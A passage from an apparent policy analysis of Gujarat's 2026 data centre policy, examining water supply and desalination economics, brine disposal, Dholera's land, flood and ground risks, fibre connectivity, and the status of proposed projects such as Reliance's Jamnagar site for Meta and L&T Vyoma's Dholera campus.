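| Microsoft, worldwide, 2024 | 0.30 | 6 | 43 |
| Limit for Gujarat's desalination subsidy | 1.04 | 20 | 150 |
| Microsoft, Asia-Pacific, 2021 | 1.65 | 32 | 238 |
| Cooling towers all year (calculated) | 1.9 | 36 | 270 |

The limit of 20 million litres a day (MLD) would be generous for a modern site that uses cooling towers only in hot weather, but too low for one that uses them all year. A desalination plant has to meet demand on the hottest days, so a site with 20 MLD of capacity might use much less on average.

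Some developers plan to use almost no water. *AdaniConneX's Vizag data centres to use air cooling, cut freshwater consumption* (The New Indian Express, 2026) describes a development of about 1 GW that AdaniConneX is building with Google in Visakhapatnam, on India's east coast. Its three sites are to use less fresh water than an Olympic swimming pool holds, about 2.5 million litres. The article doesn't say over what period, but even daily use at that level would be an eighth of 20 MLD. The figure comes from project plans, and nobody can check it until the sites are running.

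In September, a senior central government official made a similar claim about the whole industry. Fears for local water supplies are based on outdated evaporative cooling, the official told Business Standard, and closed loops, air cooling and direct-to-chip liquid cooling bring daily water demand close to zero (*Govt assuages concerns over impact on water supplies amid data centre surge*, 2026). A closed loop achieves this only if it releases its heat through a dry cooler, since one that uses a cooling tower can still consume millions of litres a day.

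Some new Indian projects still plan to use water. Assainar reports in *NMMC Proposes 30 MLD Recycled Water Plant For CtrlS Data Centre* that Navi Mumbai wants to supply one data centre company, CtrlS, with 30 million litres of recycled sewage a day. At Gujarat's ratio, that would be enough for 1.5 GW, about twice Mumbai's live capacity at the end of 2025. Unless CtrlS is reserving water for a very large expansion, it must expect to use well over one litre per kilowatt-hour.

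### Water is cheaper than electricity

If avoiding evaporation raised the PUE of the 1 GW example from 1.3 to 1.4, the site would use another 0.7 billion units of electricity a year. This would cost about ₹406 crore at ₹5.80 a unit, the Dholera price that India's industrial corridor agency, NICDC, lists in *Dholera Special Investment Region*. The agency lists treated water at ₹71 per kilolitre (1,000 litres), so 20 MLD would cost about ₹52 crore a year. At these prices, evaporative cooling would need to lower the PUE by less than 0.02 to cover the cost of its water, not counting differences in equipment and maintenance costs.

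The tariff subsidy would cover ₹70 crore a year of the air-cooled site's extra electricity. A company that avoids using water could therefore receive more each year than the policy's one-time payment to a company that builds a desalination plant.

Desalination needs little electricity by data centre standards. Most modern plants use reverse osmosis, in which pumps force seawater through membranes that hold back the salt. This typically takes 3 to 4 kWh per kilolitre. At 3.5 kWh, a 20 MLD plant would use 70,000 kWh a day, a steady draw of about 3 MW, or 0.3% of the site's electricity. Desalinating the full 150 MLD would draw about 22 MW.

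At Dholera's electricity price, the power for 20 MLD would cost around ₹15 crore a year. Building the plant would cost about ₹224 crore at the Mumbai contract's price, or ₹390 crore at Koppikar's figure. If the company repaid that over 25 years at 8% interest, the water would cost roughly ₹49 to ₹70 per kilolitre, excluding membranes, chemicals and staff. That is close to the ₹71 Dholera charges for treated water, and the subsidy would lower the cost of the plant's water by at most about ₹5 per kilolitre.

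The Hindu reports that the Dahej plant sells water to industry at ₹26 per kilolitre, compared with ₹48.50 for water from the Narmada canal. The ₹26 price almost certainly does not cover the plant's full cost, because repaying the construction cost on the same terms would take about ₹23 and leave only ₹3 for electricity and everything else. A data centre company that builds its own plant should therefore not expect to match it.

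### Required or only encouraged?

Dasgupta and colleagues describe "additional support" for companies that establish a desalination plant, and India Briefing writes that such companies "may receive" a subsidy. W.Media, citing Outlook Business, wrote after the launch that developers must build their own desalination plants to supply their data centres, but these summaries do not support that. The policy also promises to bring water to the site, which would make little sense if every developer had to produce its own.

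Ministers have also spoken of encouraging desalination. Deputy Chief Minister Sanghavi said at the launch that the state would not simply supply data centres with water meant for farmers or other industries, and had emphasised desalination for this reason, IANS reported. In September, Modhwadia told the Assembly that desalination plants would be set up, with incentives for using their water, and that newer technology would allow recycling, according to IANS. The policy almost certainly lets developers decide whether to use desalinated water, though the state could still make desalination a condition when it allots land or water to a project.

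Some developers will choose desalinated seawater anyway. Reliance, for example, plans to use it to cool a data centre for Meta at Jamnagar, according to Deccan Chronicle's *RIL, Meta Partner to Develop 168 MW AI Enabled Data Centre* (2026).

### Dholera's supply and the competition for it

Dholera currently depends on fresh water from inland. Its planners considered desalination, reservoirs and a dam across the gulf, but found that only the Narmada canal could meet the city's needs, according to *Narmada canal may quench thirst of Dholera city*, an old Eco-Business report. *Dholera ready to kickstart its plug-and-play* also names the canal as the source of the city's drinking water, and quotes a representative of the city's developer as saying there was enough water for eight chip factories. *RFQ cum RFP for Design, Construction, Operation and Maintenance*, a 2017 tender document by Thakar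 and Burhade, describes a pipeline to the city's treatment plant from the Pariyej reservoir, which probably stores canal water.

The treatment plant can supply 50 MLD and has room to expand to 150 MLD, according to Dholera SIR's *Completed Projects*. A 1 GW data centre using 20 MLD would take 40% of the current capacity, and 2.5 GW would take all of it, leaving nothing for chip factories or residents. At the policy's ratio, 7.5 GW would need 150 MLD, so if all the data centres were at Dholera, they would use the plant's entire expanded capacity.

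The volume is modest for the state as a whole. A 1979 tribunal award gives Gujarat about 11.1 billion cubic metres of Narmada water in a normal year, and 150 MLD is 0.5% of that. The same 150 MLD would still irrigate roughly 11,000 hectares of winter wheat, or supply 1.1 million people at the Indian planning standard of 135 litres a day.

The state's promises would be hardest to keep in a drought. If it guarantees data centres a continuous supply from a canal that is running low, farmers, towns or other industries will get less. A desalination plant would avoid this conflict, but only once it is running. The Dahej plant opened 30 months after its foundation stone was laid, according to DeshGujarat's *Inauguration of first industrial purpose desalination plant at Dahej today* (2022). In March 2025 the state could not give the Assembly completion dates for two other projects, including a 70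 MLD plant in Devbhoomi Dwarka district, DeshGujarat's *Gujarat govt unclear on progress and completion timelines of desalination plants* (2025) reports. A desalination plant at Dholera was still at the feasibility study stage when Construction World described the city's water system.

Recycled sewage may be a better source than seawater. It contains far less salt, so it takes less energy to purify, and Dholera lists recycled water at ₹25 per kilolitre, about a third of the price of treated fresh water. Dholera's own sewage plant starts at only 10 MLD, but *Water study under progress*, from the state's infrastructure board (GIDB), lists a study of a pipeline that would bring wastewater from Ahmedabad to Dholera for further treatment. Ahmedabad, with millions of residents, produces much more sewage than the data centres would need. In Navi Mumbai, CtrlS would pay for the entire treatment plant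 and pipeline and buy the water at ₹22 per kilolitre. According to the two summaries, Gujarat's policy subsidises desalination but not the reuse of sewage.

Policy Mandala objects that large parts of Gujarat are prone to drought and that the state has not explained how it will combine fresh water, recycled water and desalination. It suggests that the state track water consumption and link continued incentives to verified results, citing the European Union, where data centres report their water use. Kava and Karunakaran report in *Karnataka’s new data centre policy puts water, energy in focus* that Karnataka's 2026 policy promises a tighter check on how much water and power data centres use. Without water-use figures from each site, nobody outside the government could tell whether Gujarat was keeping its promise to farmers.

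### Brine in the Gulf of Khambhat

Reverse osmosis turns only about 40% of its seawater intake into fresh water. A plant producing 20 million litres a day (MLD) of fresh water would draw in 50 MLD of seawater and return 30 MLD of brine, about two-thirds saltier than the sea. Producing 150 MLD of fresh water would leave 225 MLD of brine.

Dholera lies on the Gulf of Khambhat, where the tide can rise and fall by about 10 metres. Strong currents would quickly dilute a desalination plant's brine in the deeper channels. But near the shore, the water is shallow and the sea retreats across wide mudflats, so a discharge pipe that ended there could leave pools of very salty water at low tide. The plant would need a long pipe to a channel that stays full, and equipment to remove the gulf's heavy silt before the water reached its membranes.

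Mohan (2026) reports in *Mumbai will get its first desalination plant* that fishermen at Gorai oppose the city's planned plant because they fear its brine will ruin their fishing grounds. Marine surveys usually find higher salinity only within a few hundred metres of well-designed outfalls, but that can still matter to people who fish close to shore.

An alternative is to evaporate the brine on land. AECOM's drawings for a trial plant at Dholera, *Demonstration of Renewable Energy Based Sea Water Desalination Technologies*, appear to show the brine going to a salt pan, a shallow pond where the sun dries it. This suits a small trial better than a 1 GW data centre, because 30 MLD of brine would need more than 7 square kilometres of ponds if they lost 1.5 metres of water a year.

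Kalpasar, a much larger project, could rule out desalination on this coast. Gujarat has long planned this dam across the gulf, which would create a huge freshwater reservoir, and its detailed project report is nearly complete, according to ANI's *Indo-Dutch Team Finalizes Kalpasar Project DPR in Gujarat* (2026). The road and railway planned with the dam would reach the western shore at Bhavnagar, south of Dholera, so Dholera's coast would probably face the reservoir. Data centres there would gain a large source of fresh water, but a desalination plant would lose its seawater and could not discharge brine into a reservoir meant for irrigation. A plant built around 2030 could easily run until 2055, so a developer would need to know the state's plans for the dam before choosing a site.

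## Dholera: land, flood risk and network links

Dholera is an old port town on the Gulf of Khambhat, about 100 km south-west of Ahmedabad. The state and central governments are building an industrial city of the same name around it, on some 900 square kilometres of farmland, salt flats and mud. In 2009 Gujarat passed the law that made the city possible, and planners expected it to have about two million residents by around 2040. The city's area is about three-fifths that of Delhi's territory, which covers nearly 1,500 square kilometres, although IANS reported that Modhwadia told the Assembly it would be three times the size of Delhi.

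### What stands there in late 2026

Most of the building so far is in the Activation Area, a first phase of about 22.5 square kilometres, or 2.5% of Dholera's planned area. It has wide roads, buried utilities and the water and sewage plants. The renewable power company ReNew makes solar cells and modules at Dholera, and Tata Electronics is building a chip factory. Hardly anyone lives in the new city yet, apart from residents of the villages that were already there. According to an official factsheet reported in IANS's *Gujarat emerges as hub for semiconductor projects as Dholera builds supporting township* (2026), housing and commercial buildings are due to be finished between mid-2027 and the end of that year.

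The larger projects have mostly run late.

| Project | Earlier date | Latest known position |
|---|---|---|
| Expressway to Ahmedabad, 109 km | Around 2024 | Open since 31 March 2026 |
| Airport, first phase | Mid-2026 | Due by the end of 2026 |
| Tata chip factory | Production by the end of 2026 | Production due in mid-2028 |
| Solar park, 5 GW | 5 GW by 2030 | Tata Power opened 300 MW in 2022 |
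| Fast railway to Ahmedabad, 134 km | None | Central government approved it in May 2026 |

The central cabinet approved the airport in June 2022 and allowed 48 months for construction. In July 2026 the aviation minister said that the runway was finished and the whole project about 80% complete, and hoped to open the airport in September or October, according to IANS's *Gujarat's Dholera International Airport 80 pc completed* (2026). By mid-November the target was the end of the year, according to a state press release reported in webindia123's *Dholera SIR accelerates development as Indias first Semicon City* (2026).

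Small projects have also been delayed. The September factsheet gave the end of that month as the deadline for investor accommodation. In mid-November a 42-room guest house, probably the same project, was still "nearing completion", according to IANS's *Dholera's urban makeover* (2026).

The chip factory, at ₹91,000 crore, is the most important of these projects and has changed the most. A Bloomberg report relayed by the Chinese news site ifeng (2026) gives the new date as mid-2028, and Hindustan Times' *India's first wafer from Dholera semiconductor plant likely in 2028* (2026) also gives that year. Hsiao's *Tata's India chip debut reportedly to lean on 90nm* (2026) reports that the factory will start with 90-nanometre technology, which is about two decades old, rather than the 28-nanometre process Tata had publicised. Tata told Bloomberg that it had always meant to start with older processes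 and add 28 nanometres later. It has since announced partnerships to speed up the work, according to webindia123's *Global Partners line up for Tata Electronics' Dholera Fab* (2026).

Neither process can make the processors in an AI data centre, which need technology several generations newer, so the factory can supply little to data centres. But it gives the state a reason to finish the roads, power lines and water supply that the factory and data centres both need.

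Given this record, a developer would be wise to add one or two years to any official date at Dholera. A data centre delayed that long would not lose its subsidies, since companies have eight years to make their eligible investment, but the delay would tie up capital. The unfinished town should matter less, because a data centre campus needs far fewer workers after construction than the special economic zone around the chip factory. The central government estimates that the zone could employ 21,000 people on 66 hectares.

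### Why the state wants data centres there

Outlook India reports that the government considers Dholera suitable because it has large plots, wide roads, underground utility corridors and nearby solar power. Dholera can lease a company one large plot, whereas a developer in Mumbai may have to combine land from several owners and dig up streets to bring in cables. The utility corridors are ducts beside the roads where operators can lay or repair fibre without digging. They help less with electricity, because a gigawatt campus needs its own high-voltage lines.

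The state plans about 5 GW of data centres in the region, with proposed investment of ₹5 lakh crore, according to Hindustan Times' *Can Dholera become India's next industrial hub?* (2026). If a 1 GW campus takes 100 to 200 hectares, 5 GW would need 5 to 10 square kilometres. That is about 1% of the region at most, but 22% to 44% of the Activation Area, so the state would probably have to extend roads and drains to new land.

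The solar park is an advantage, but even when finished it would supply only about two-fifths of the green power that 5 GW of data centres would need. At the ratios of the 1 GW example, those data centres would use about 46 TWh a year, of which 23 TWh would have to be green. The finished 5 GW park would produce about 9.6 TWh a year at a capacity factor of 22%.

At the policy's launch, Sanghavi said that Dholera was becoming "the world's largest data centre city" and already had the infrastructure for hyperscale projects, IANS reported. The infrastructure claim is premature, since the substation planned for Dholera could supply little more than one 1 GW campus. Becoming the world's largest is an ambition, as Northern Virginia, the largest cluster today, has at least 4 GW and is still growing. Dholera also has a rival within India in Andhra Pradesh, which is planning its grid for nearly twice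 the capacity that Gujarat has in mind for Dholera.

Sanghavi also promised to show investors the available plots and to assign each company a senior officer to deal with other departments on its behalf. Urban Acres, a property news site, reports that L&T Vyoma still has to study whether the land, grid and water at Dholera suit its campus.

### How the state assembles land, and who objects

Gujarat already owned part of the site, including much of the Activation Area. For the rest, it relies mainly on land pooling under the state's town planning law. The authority maps every holding in an area, keeps up to half of each for roads, public uses and plots to sell or lease, and returns the rest to the owner as a regularly shaped plot, often in a different place. It pays compensation for the land it keeps and can charge owners for the improvements. A company set up by the state and central governments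 then allots industrial plots to investors, usually on 99-year leases.

A farmer with 4 hectares would keep 2 and, leaving compensation and charges aside, would break even only if the price per hectare doubled. Officials expect roads and factories to raise it by much more. Modhwadia recalled that land in the area cost around ₹1,500 an acre in 2000, and prices have since risen enormously. But the gain goes to whoever owns the land when the price rises, and a family that lives by farming cannot easily wait twenty years for a buyer. Farm labourers and herders who use common grazing land have no plot to exchange.

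Farmers' groups have opposed the project since its early years. They argued that land pooling let the state avoid the consent and compensation rules of India's 2013 land acquisition law. They also objected that the government had promised their villages irrigation from the Narmada canal, then planned a city there instead. In late 2015 the Gujarat High Court ordered the authorities to maintain the status quo while it heard the farmers' case.

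Modhwadia, however, told the Assembly in September that local residents and leaders had recognised the project's potential and cooperated with land acquisition. Many owners probably did, especially those who expected to sell at a profit, but the statement is not true of everyone affected. The dispute matters to data centre developers mainly if they take newly pooled land, because land the government has long owned carries less risk of a lawsuit.

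### Water from the rivers and the sea

Much of Dholera lies less than 10 metres above mean sea level, on a plain so flat that it drains slowly. Several rivers cross the plain from higher ground in the west to the gulf, and in a heavy monsoon they flood the fields. Critics have pointed to this waterlogging for more than a decade.

The tide makes drainage harder. The tidal range is about 10 metres, and the highest tides reach roughly 5 metres above mean sea level. Drains that empty into tidal creeks then stop flowing, or need gates to keep the sea out. If 300 mm of rain fell on the Activation Area in a day, which is possible on this coast, it would bring 6.75 million cubic metres of water. If high tide closed the outlets for four hours, the area would have to hold about 1.1 million cubic metres, a layer 5 cm deep if spread evenly. Storm drains and ponds can cope with that. The greater danger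 is river water from a much larger catchment, so the city also depends on wider river channels and embankments.

A developer can protect its own site by raising it. Lifting 150 hectares by 2 metres takes 3 million cubic metres of earth. At an assumed ₹500 per cubic metre, this would cost ₹150 crore, or 0.2% of the ₹80,000 crore assumed earlier for a 1 GW project. The policy also lets developers put generators and transformers on upper floors or roofs, which helps. But a raised campus pushes floodwater onto lower ground, including villages, so the region still needs drainage even if developers raise their own plots. Staff and diesel deliveries also need a road that stays open during floods.

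Cyclones are a rarer threat. Tauktae struck the Gujarat coast in May 2021 and crossed the peninsula west of the gulf. A storm that pushed water up the gulf at high tide could flood land that the tide alone never reaches.

Sea-level rise will slowly add to the flood risk. The IPCC, the UN's climate science panel, projects a global rise of around 0.2 metres by 2050 and, depending on emissions, about 0.3 to 1 metre by 2100. Projections for Bhavnagar, a port about 50 km south of Dholera, are towards the upper end of that range. Over the 20 years that a data centre built around 2030 would draw subsidies, the rise would be small compared with the 2 metres of fill in the example. Roads and embankments have to last longer, so the state will have to build them higher now or raise them later. The Kalpasar dam, if Gujarat builds it, could shield this coast from the tide altogether, but the rivers would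 still need an outlet.

### Salt, soft ground and earthquakes

Dholera's soil is so salty that the state's foresters plant trees in drums to keep the roots out of it. IANS's *Gujarat minister reviews Dholera green belt project, semiconductor plant progress* (2026) reports that 94 to 97% of the saplings survive. Chlorides in salty soil also rust the steel inside concrete, and sulphates attack the cement, so engineers use denser concrete, sulphate-resistant cement and waterproof membranes below ground.

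The clay is a bigger structural problem because it compresses under weight and can swell when wet. One of Nvidia's 72-GPU racks weighs about 1.4 tonnes. If one part of a hall sinks more than another, the movement can strain cooling pipes. Builders usually avoid this by resting heavy structures on piles that reach firmer ground. If deep foundations added ₹10,000 per square metre, 300,000 square metres of buildings would cost ₹300 crore more.

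India's building code has long placed Dholera in zone III, the second-lowest of its four earthquake zones. Even a distant earthquake can cause serious damage on soft ground. In the 2001 Bhuj earthquake, dozens of multi-storey buildings collapsed and more than 700 people died in Ahmedabad, which is about 240 km from the epicentre, almost the same distance as Dholera. Poor construction caused much of the damage, and a well-designed data centre should withstand similar shaking. Builders may also have to compact any loose, wet sand under a site, because shaking can briefly make it behave like a liquid.

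Fill and foundations together cost ₹450 crore in these examples, or about 0.6% of the project total. The extra 2.5% capital subsidy at Dholera would more than cover that. Poor ground therefore justifies a careful survey of the plot but gives a developer little reason to reject the region. Drainage and embankments beyond the plot boundary are a more serious concern because the developer does not control them.

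### Training models and serving users

Data centres also need fibre links to their users and to other data centres. Light travels through fibre at about 200,000 km per second, so every 100 km of cable adds 1 millisecond to a round trip. A signal from Dholera would take 6 milliseconds to reach Mumbai and return on a fibre route of about 600 km. A round trip to Delhi would take about 11 milliseconds, and one to Marseille, where many cables from India reach Europe, would take about 100. Equipment along the way adds a little more.

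Training an AI model depends very little on these distances, because the chips exchange huge amounts of data mostly inside the campus. The text used to train a large model might fill 80 terabytes, which a link of 100 gigabits per second could deliver in under two hours. Sending out the finished model, at one trillion parameters and two bytes each, would take less than three minutes. Ten petabytes of video would take nine days, still a small part of a training run that lasts months. The exception is training one model at several sites at once, because those sites need very fast links to each other throughout.

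Serving users is more demanding because each request must travel to the data centre and back. A chatbot often takes hundreds of milliseconds to begin its answer, so the 6 milliseconds to Mumbai make no noticeable difference. That delay does matter for financial trading, and for cloud databases that keep identical copies at several sites and wait for each copy to confirm a change. Cloud companies usually keep such sites within about 100 km of each other.

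Requests from Indian users travel over domestic fibre and do not need a submarine cable. The cables matter for serving customers abroad, and so for the foreign cloud providers that the national tax holiday is meant to attract. These providers would care about reliability as much as speed, and would want at least two or three routes that share no trench, bridge or landing point, so that one cut could not isolate the campus. In September 2025, damage to cables in the Red Sea slowed internet traffic in India.

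### Where the cables land

India's international cables come ashore mainly at Mumbai and Chennai, with smaller landings at Kochi, Thoothukudi and Thiruvananthapuram. Gujarat has no cable landings, although it has the longest coastline of any Indian state. International traffic from Dholera would therefore normally go through Mumbai first. Outlook India puts Mumbai and Chennai ahead of Gujarat, and their cable landings explain part of that lead.

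Modhwadia told the Assembly that the state would develop cable landing stations, the buildings where submarine cables connect to the land network, and write a separate policy for them. According to IANS, a station at Diu or Chorwad could serve data centres in GIFT City, the state's finance district near Gandhinagar, and the state was also considering Porbandar, Surat and Dholera.

| Possible site | Coast | Straight-line distance to Dholera |
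|---|---|---|
| Porbandar | Open Arabian Sea | About 280 km |
| Chorwad | Open Arabian Sea | About 250 km |
| Diu | Open Arabian Sea | About 210 km |
| Surat | Eastern side of the gulf's mouth | About 140 km, across the gulf |
| Dholera | Upper gulf | None |

Of the possible landing sites for a submarine cable, Dholera is the most convenient on land but the hardest to reach by sea. Strong currents in the gulf move the silt and sandbanks that would cover a buried cable, ships' anchors could catch it, and it would have to cross wide mudflats to reach shore. The Kalpasar dam, if Gujarat builds it, would stand between Dholera and the open sea. Landing the cable on the open coast at Porbandar, Chorwad or Diu and completing the route over land would avoid these problems and is very probably the better choice. The extra 200 to 300 km of land fibre would add only 2 or 3 milliseconds of delay, and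 a 300 km line would cost about ₹45 crore at an assumed ₹15 lakh per kilometre.

Gujarat's landing-station policy would not apply in Diu, which belongs to a union territory run by the central government. On its own coast, Gujarat could offer land, power and faster permission to dig, but the central government licenses international cables.

The state also has to persuade cable owners to land cables in Gujarat. They choose landing points where they expect traffic, while data centre companies prefer places that already have cables. One very large customer can solve this by paying for both a data centre and a cable landing, as Google plans to do at Visakhapatnam. A new international cable usually takes three years or more from contract to first use, so a station in Gujarat is unlikely to carry traffic before 2030. Dholera's first data centres will probably depend on Mumbai for their foreign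 links, and they could begin with training AI models, which needs those links least.

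## Who has applied and what is being built

By early November 2026, companies had proposed 27 data centres in Gujarat, totalling about 24 GW. That is about twice Europe's capacity, which Modhwadia put at 11.9 GW in the Assembly in September, according to IANS. Almost none of the proposed capacity has been built. Only Reliance Industries, India's largest private company, appears to be building a large data centre in the state, at Jamnagar, which it announced in 2025.

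### How the total grew

| Date (2026) | Projects | Capacity | Proposed investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9-10 July | Not given | 10 GW, or more than 15 GW | Not given |
| 11 September | 19, from 17 applicants | 17 GW | ₹17 lakh crore |
| 5 November | 27 | 24 GW | Over ₹23 lakh crore |
| 5 November, Dholera only | 19 | 17 GW | Over ₹18 lakh crore |

The July total is the least certain. On launch day, the IANS report *Gujarat Data Centre Policy 2026-29* put investor interest at more than double the 7.5 GW target. W.Media wrote that Modhwadia expected India to reach 5 GW with the projects then planned, and that Gujarat's proposals would "push capacity to 10 GW". This could mean that the proposals added only 5 GW, but the state was already planning to develop up to 8 GW of them, so 10 GW is more likely to be their total. The higher IANS figure probably includes early enquiries.

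The November figures come from the Times of India, as relayed by Akila News. Its figures for Dholera alone, 19 projects and 17 GW, match those Modhwadia gave for the whole state eight weeks earlier. This may be a coincidence, or the minister may have read out the Dholera figures, in which case the state total grew more slowly in the autumn than the table suggests. Either way, companies want to build more than three times the 5 GW that the state plans at Dholera.

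The ₹23 lakh crore proposed for data centres in Gujarat is more than India's 50 largest companies together invested over five years. At its annual meeting in June, Reliance told shareholders that it had invested ₹6.5 lakh crore in that period, almost a third of the 50 companies' total, according to Reliance Industries' *Growth is Life*. That puts the total at about ₹20 lakh crore. Even if the Gujarat investment were spread over the eight years the policy allows, companies would spend ₹2.9 lakh crore a year, nearly three-quarters of what all 50 invested in an average year.

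### The applicants

Akila News names seven of the applicants, all Indian: Reliance, Adani Infra, HyperVault, Welspun, Torrent Power, UPL and Larsen & Toubro (L&T). Modhwadia told the Assembly that international companies had also applied, but did not name them.

Most of the seven are better known for other businesses. Adani Infra belongs to the Adani Group, which runs ports and power plants and builds data centres through a joint venture, AdaniConneX. Torrent Power supplies electricity in Ahmedabad and Surat, Welspun makes steel pipes and towels, and UPL makes pesticides. Such companies know how to obtain land and power and manage large construction projects, which are a big part of the work, but they would still need customers for the data centres.

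HyperVault is the only specialist. The software company Tata Consultancy Services set it up to build AI data centres, and Knight Frank lists its plan as about 1 GW across India for US$6.5 billion over five to seven years. The average proposal in Gujarat is 0.9 GW, nearly as much as HyperVault plans for the whole country. AdaniConneX plans to expand from 2 GW to 5 GW across India. If Adani or HyperVault has offered Gujarat several hundred megawatts, it has probably discussed some of the same capacity with other states.

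### From proposal to operation

A proposal goes through several stages before it becomes a data centre. It starts as a non-binding expression of interest. Both sides then sign a memorandum of understanding, which usually commits neither to build or pay for anything. After the state gives in-principle approval, the project needs a signed customer to provide income that banks can lend against. Construction and operation come last. The order can vary, and a company that does not need subsidies can skip the state's approval.

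| Project | Capacity | Stage in early December 2026 | First announced | At least 150 MW? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reliance, Jamnagar, first phase | 120 MW | Under construction, due by the end of 2026 | 2025 | Not by itself |
| Reliance for Meta, Jamnagar | 168 MW | Customer signed, due by June 2028 | June 2026 | Yes, if this is IT load |
| L&T Vyoma, Dholera | 250 MW | Memorandum signed | February 2026 | Yes |
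| Yotta and Sharjah, GIFT City | Not disclosed | Plan | About March 2026 | Unknown |
| Adani Infra, HyperVault, Welspun, Torrent Power, UPL | Not disclosed | Proposal | Reported in November 2026 | Presumably |

Neither the state nor any applicant appears to have announced an in-principle approval under the policy by early December. The state had probably not granted any, because Reliance, L&T, Torrent Power and UPL are listed companies and would normally have to disclose an approval this important.

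On 2 December, the state signed 21 memoranda worth ₹27,600 crore, most of them through the department that runs the data centre policy. webindia123's *Gujarat signs 21 MoUs worth Rs 27,600 crore* (2026) lists semiconductors, space technology, multinational companies' service centres and biotechnology among the sectors, but not data centres. The average data centre proposal is worth about ₹85,000 crore, three times the value of all 21 memoranda. The state may be saving its data centre announcements for its investment summit in January 2027. Companies that sign memoranda there will still need the High Powered Committee's approval to receive subsidies.

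### Reliance's own data centre at Jamnagar

Reliance plans a 1 GW data centre campus at Jamnagar, on Gujarat's north-western coast, where it runs the world's largest oil refinery. It could later expand the campus to several gigawatts. Knight Frank lists an estimated cost of US$20-30 billion, or roughly ₹190-290 crore per megawatt. That per-megawatt figure is two to three times the average for the state's 27 proposals and presumably includes the computers.

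Reliance promised in June to commission the first 120 MW by the end of 2026 (Yadav, 2026, *Reliance AGM 2026*). It was already deploying a first batch of Nvidia's GB300 chips, which it said matched more than 75,000 H100s, an older Nvidia chip, at answering users' requests. It said the full 120 MW could provide the equivalent of more than 200,000 H100s. If power use grows in proportion, the first batch needs about 45 MW. Reliance could therefore meet its deadline by switching on the buildings and power supply while more than half the space for computers was still empty.

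There was no public sign in early December that the site was running. In prepared remarks on Reliance's quarterly results on 30 October, managers discussed businesses ranging from oil refining to ice cream but did not mention the data centre, according to Reliance Industries' *Webcast & Transcript* (2026). They also described the group's capital spending as almost flat. A company about to open one of the country's largest AI sites might be expected to mention it, but the remarks are weak evidence of a delay, because 120 MW is a small project for a company that invested ₹1.44 lakh crore in the last financial year.

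The policy had no part in this project. Outlook Money's *Reliance Industries share price jumps over 3% after Q2 results* reports that Reliance was already setting up a gigawatt-scale data centre at Jamnagar with Google Cloud, some months before the state launched the policy. The first phase is 30 MW below the policy's minimum, so it could qualify only as part of a larger project. The money Reliance spent before approval would probably not count towards the subsidies.

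Later phases could qualify for the subsidies. Reliance plans to invest ₹10 lakh crore in data centres of several gigawatts, according to Reliance Industries' *Digital Services*. That equals about seven years of the whole group's capital spending at last year's rate, so the subsidies could influence how quickly Reliance builds and how much it builds in Gujarat. It could also build elsewhere, since it is a partner in a 1 GW campus planned at Visakhapatnam.

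### The data centre for Meta

Meta is the only large customer that has publicly signed up for a new data centre in Gujarat. Reliance Industries' *Reliance and Meta to Develop AI-Enabled Data Centre in Jamnagar, Gujarat* (2026), a press release of 10 June, describes a 168 MW site that Reliance will design, build and run, with delivery within two years. Meta will lease the site for its global operations and has an option to expand. Its capacity equals 45% of all the data centre capacity that opened in India's main markets in 2025.

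Reliance and Meta announced the deal a month before the state launched the policy. Reliance may well have known that incentives were coming, because newspapers had reported in February that the state was drafting them, but the companies' announcement did not make the project conditional on them. The companies had reasons unrelated to the policy to choose Jamnagar. Reliance has renewable power and a fibre network, and it can use desalinated seawater for cooling.

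The project could still qualify for subsidies. It will run on renewable energy, so it should meet the 51% rule, but it might be too small. If 168 MW is the IT load, the project is just above the minimum, but if it is the power supply for the whole site, a PUE of 1.3 would leave only 129 MW for the computers, which is below the minimum. Reliance could try to solve this by applying for both Jamnagar sites as one project or by including Meta's expansion.

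If the state approved it, the ₹1 tariff subsidy would be worth about ₹153 crore a year, or ₹3,060 crore over 20 years, at the ratios of the 1 GW example. *Meta strikes its first India data-centre deal with Reliance* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Meta will pay the full cost of the site's power and water, so the subsidy would lower Meta's bill unless the lease lets Reliance keep it. In either case, Gujarat would be subsidising a data centre that the companies had already agreed to build without the policy.

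### L&T at Dholera and Yotta at GIFT City

L&T Vyoma's 250 MW campus is the best-documented project at Dholera, but the company has not committed to building it. DeshGujarat describes the February 2026 memorandum as a statement of mutual intent. After it finishes studying the site, L&T Vyoma must still agree binding contracts with the state and obtain permits.

*Gujarat to Build 250 MW Green AI Data Centre at Dholera*, a report on the news site NewKerala, says the campus should be operating by 2028. DeshGujarat, citing an official statement, says development is proposed to start that year. The later timetable is much more plausible because the company has not finished choosing its plot.

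The memorandum refers to the old IT/ITeS policy, so the new policy did not prompt the project. But the old subsidies would have covered less than 1% of the cost, so the new policy could determine whether L&T goes ahead. L&T is on the November list, which suggests that it has applied under the new terms, though it may have changed the size of the project.

Other companies were also considering Dholera before the policy. In February, a headline in Vibes of India put the expected data centre investment there at ₹4 lakh crore, which would pay for about 4 GW at L&T Vyoma's prices. By November the figure was over ₹18 lakh crore. The policy, or the expectation of it, probably explains much of the increase, but worldwide demand for AI computing also grew over the same months.

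Modhwadia told the Assembly that Chief Minister Patel had made plans around six months earlier for a data centre in GIFT City with Yotta, an Indian data centre company, and the government of Sharjah, in the United Arab Emirates. He gave no capacity, cost or opening date. For comparison, Knight Frank lists a Yotta investment of more than US$2 billion in over 20,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips. In racks like those described earlier, that many chips would need only about 33 MW. A project of similar size in GIFT City would be far too small for the policy.

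### How many plans become data centres

Gujarat has almost no track record with commercial data centres to judge by. Before the policy, Gujarat Samachar claimed that the state had no commercial data centres, only small ones that companies and GIFT City ran for their own needs. The claim probably overlooked a few small commercial sites, but none was close to 150 MW.

India's record is a better guide. Live capacity in the seven main markets grew from 296 MW in 2016 to 1.6 GW in 2025, an average of about 145 MW a year. Annual additions were higher at the end of that period, reaching 361.6 MW in 2024 and 371.5 MW in 2025. But developers announce projects much faster than they build them. At the end of 2025 they had 322 MW under construction and 8.3 GW in longer-term plans, so less than 4% of the combined total was being built.

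That 4% shows how much developers were building at one moment. They will eventually complete a larger share, because many of the plans are recent. Nobody appears to have published a reliable completion rate for Indian data centres. In Mumbai, the most mature market, developers have 1,543 MW of projects with power and planning permits but no work on site, and another 2,209 MW with land but without all the permits. Knight Frank expects Mumbai's live capacity to grow by only about 100 MW by 2027.

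Many of Gujarat's 27 proposals are probably less advanced than the projects Knight Frank counts as "early stage". Knight Frank uses that label only once the developer has secured land, but a developer can submit an expression of interest in Gujarat without having any.

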